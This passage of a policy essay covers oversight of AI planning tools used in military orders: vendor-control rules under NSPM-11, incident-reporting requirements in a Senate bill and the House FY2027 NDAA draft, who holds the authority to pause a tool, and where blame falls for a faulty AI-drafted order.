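The vendor can't fill that gap. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade a system that forces depend on. Agencies must also prevent a company from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is very helpful for retesting because it should end silent updates. The ban on disabling systems also makes sense, because a company that objects to a war could otherwise withdraw a planning tool during an attack. But the ban means that a company that discovers a dangerous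 fault can't switch off the model. It has to persuade the government to act, so the government needs someone with the authority to act the same day.

A Senate bill would at least speed up warnings about problems with AI models. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the bill, by Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, which covers AI contractors with deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate. The seven days start only when the company finds that a problem is "material", which gives it some room to delay reporting. The bill is also mainly about security,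 and a model that has started to omit load limits might not count as a security problem.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* comes closer to a withdrawal rule, though this May 2026 draft may differ from the final law. It would create a programme for reporting AI incidents, including cases where a system's reliability falls materially or where it could foreseeably have caused significant harm. A critical omission that an engineer caught an hour before the order went out could qualify. After certain incidents, the department would need a written plan for correcting the fault before the system went back into use, and would have to confirm that it had implemented any measures in the plan. That last requirement needs strengthening because a team can install a correction that doesn't work, so officers should also see the new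 version pass the packet that the old one failed.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to AI systems that people can disengage or deactivate when the systems behave in unintended ways. Such behaviour is seldom obvious in an AI-drafted order, so the principle is of little use to a headquarters until somebody sets a threshold for switching the tool off, such as three bad drafts in twenty.

In a workable arrangement, any officer in the brigade could pause the tool for one order, the operations officer could suspend it throughout the brigade, and one named programme official could withdraw the version everywhere. None of them should need the vendor's consent, and an officer who pauses the tool in good faith shouldn't suffer for it. The House draft includes similar protection for people who report incidents.

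### Who answers for a bad order

The commander who approves an order is responsible for it, no matter who or what drafted it. The sentence in NSPM-11 that keeps commanders "responsible and accountable" concerns civil liberties, privacy, censorship and unlawful surveillance, so it adds less to this rule than its wording suggests. Responsibility for an order that sends tanks onto a weak bridge comes from the ordinary rules of command.

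Those rules settle who signed the order, but not always who should have prevented the mistake. Suppose the brigade's order sends 60-tonne tanks over the 40-tonne bridge and the bridge collapses. Who is to blame depends on facts that the order's wording doesn't show. If the retest had shown that the tool misses limits in scanned tables, and the brigade had been warned to check them, the staff failed to do its job. If the programme office knew about the fault and didn't disclose it, the office bears most of the blame. If the vendor changed the model without notice after the retest, it broke the terms that NSPM-11 directs agencies to demand.

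Commanders can reasonably answer for using an untested version of a tool, but not for a fault that somebody else hid from them. An investigator can tell these cases apart only with records of the tool's version, the retest results, the warnings the brigade received and the name of the officer who checked the draft. Without these records, the blame will probably fall on that officer, who had the least power over the tool.

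The House draft would make the department update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that materially influences decisions about using force, explicitly including systems for operational planning. The updated policies would have to cover traceability, periodic review and procedures for fielding systems quickly after material changes to software, models or data. Basumallik and colleagues add that the House version calls for procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end the use of force. These requirements might not cover a staff tool that only drafts fuel tables, although an error in a fuel table can stop a tank brigade.

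### What legislators can see

Members of the US defence committees can hold hearings, request classified briefings and ask GAO to investigate. GAO's findings on the three filled posts show how useful such investigations can be. But members have to know what to ask for. Basumallik and colleagues note that Senator Banks wrote to Hegseth in March to request a briefing on the steering committee, and they think sustained interest from even one or a few members could keep such a body from becoming a formality.

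Secrecy limits what anyone else can learn. The Pentagon decided to hold back its report on the Minab school strike until after the elections, even though the strike itself is no secret. A bad plan that the staff caught in time will probably never become public. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned that a tool overlooks scanned tables could use that. The House draft handles the problem fairly well. It would require an annual report from 2027 to 2031, which would be unclassified but could have a secret annex. The public part would have to give the number of incidents and vulnerabilities and summarise the trends and corrections.

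Legislators should also ask how many versions of each planning tool the department fielded in the year, how many of those it retested before fielding, how many sampled drafts contained a critical error, and how often somebody suspended a tool. An enemy could not learn from these counts how to fool the tools. If a headquarters had fielded nine versions and retested two, a committee could ask about the other seven without seeing any operation orders.
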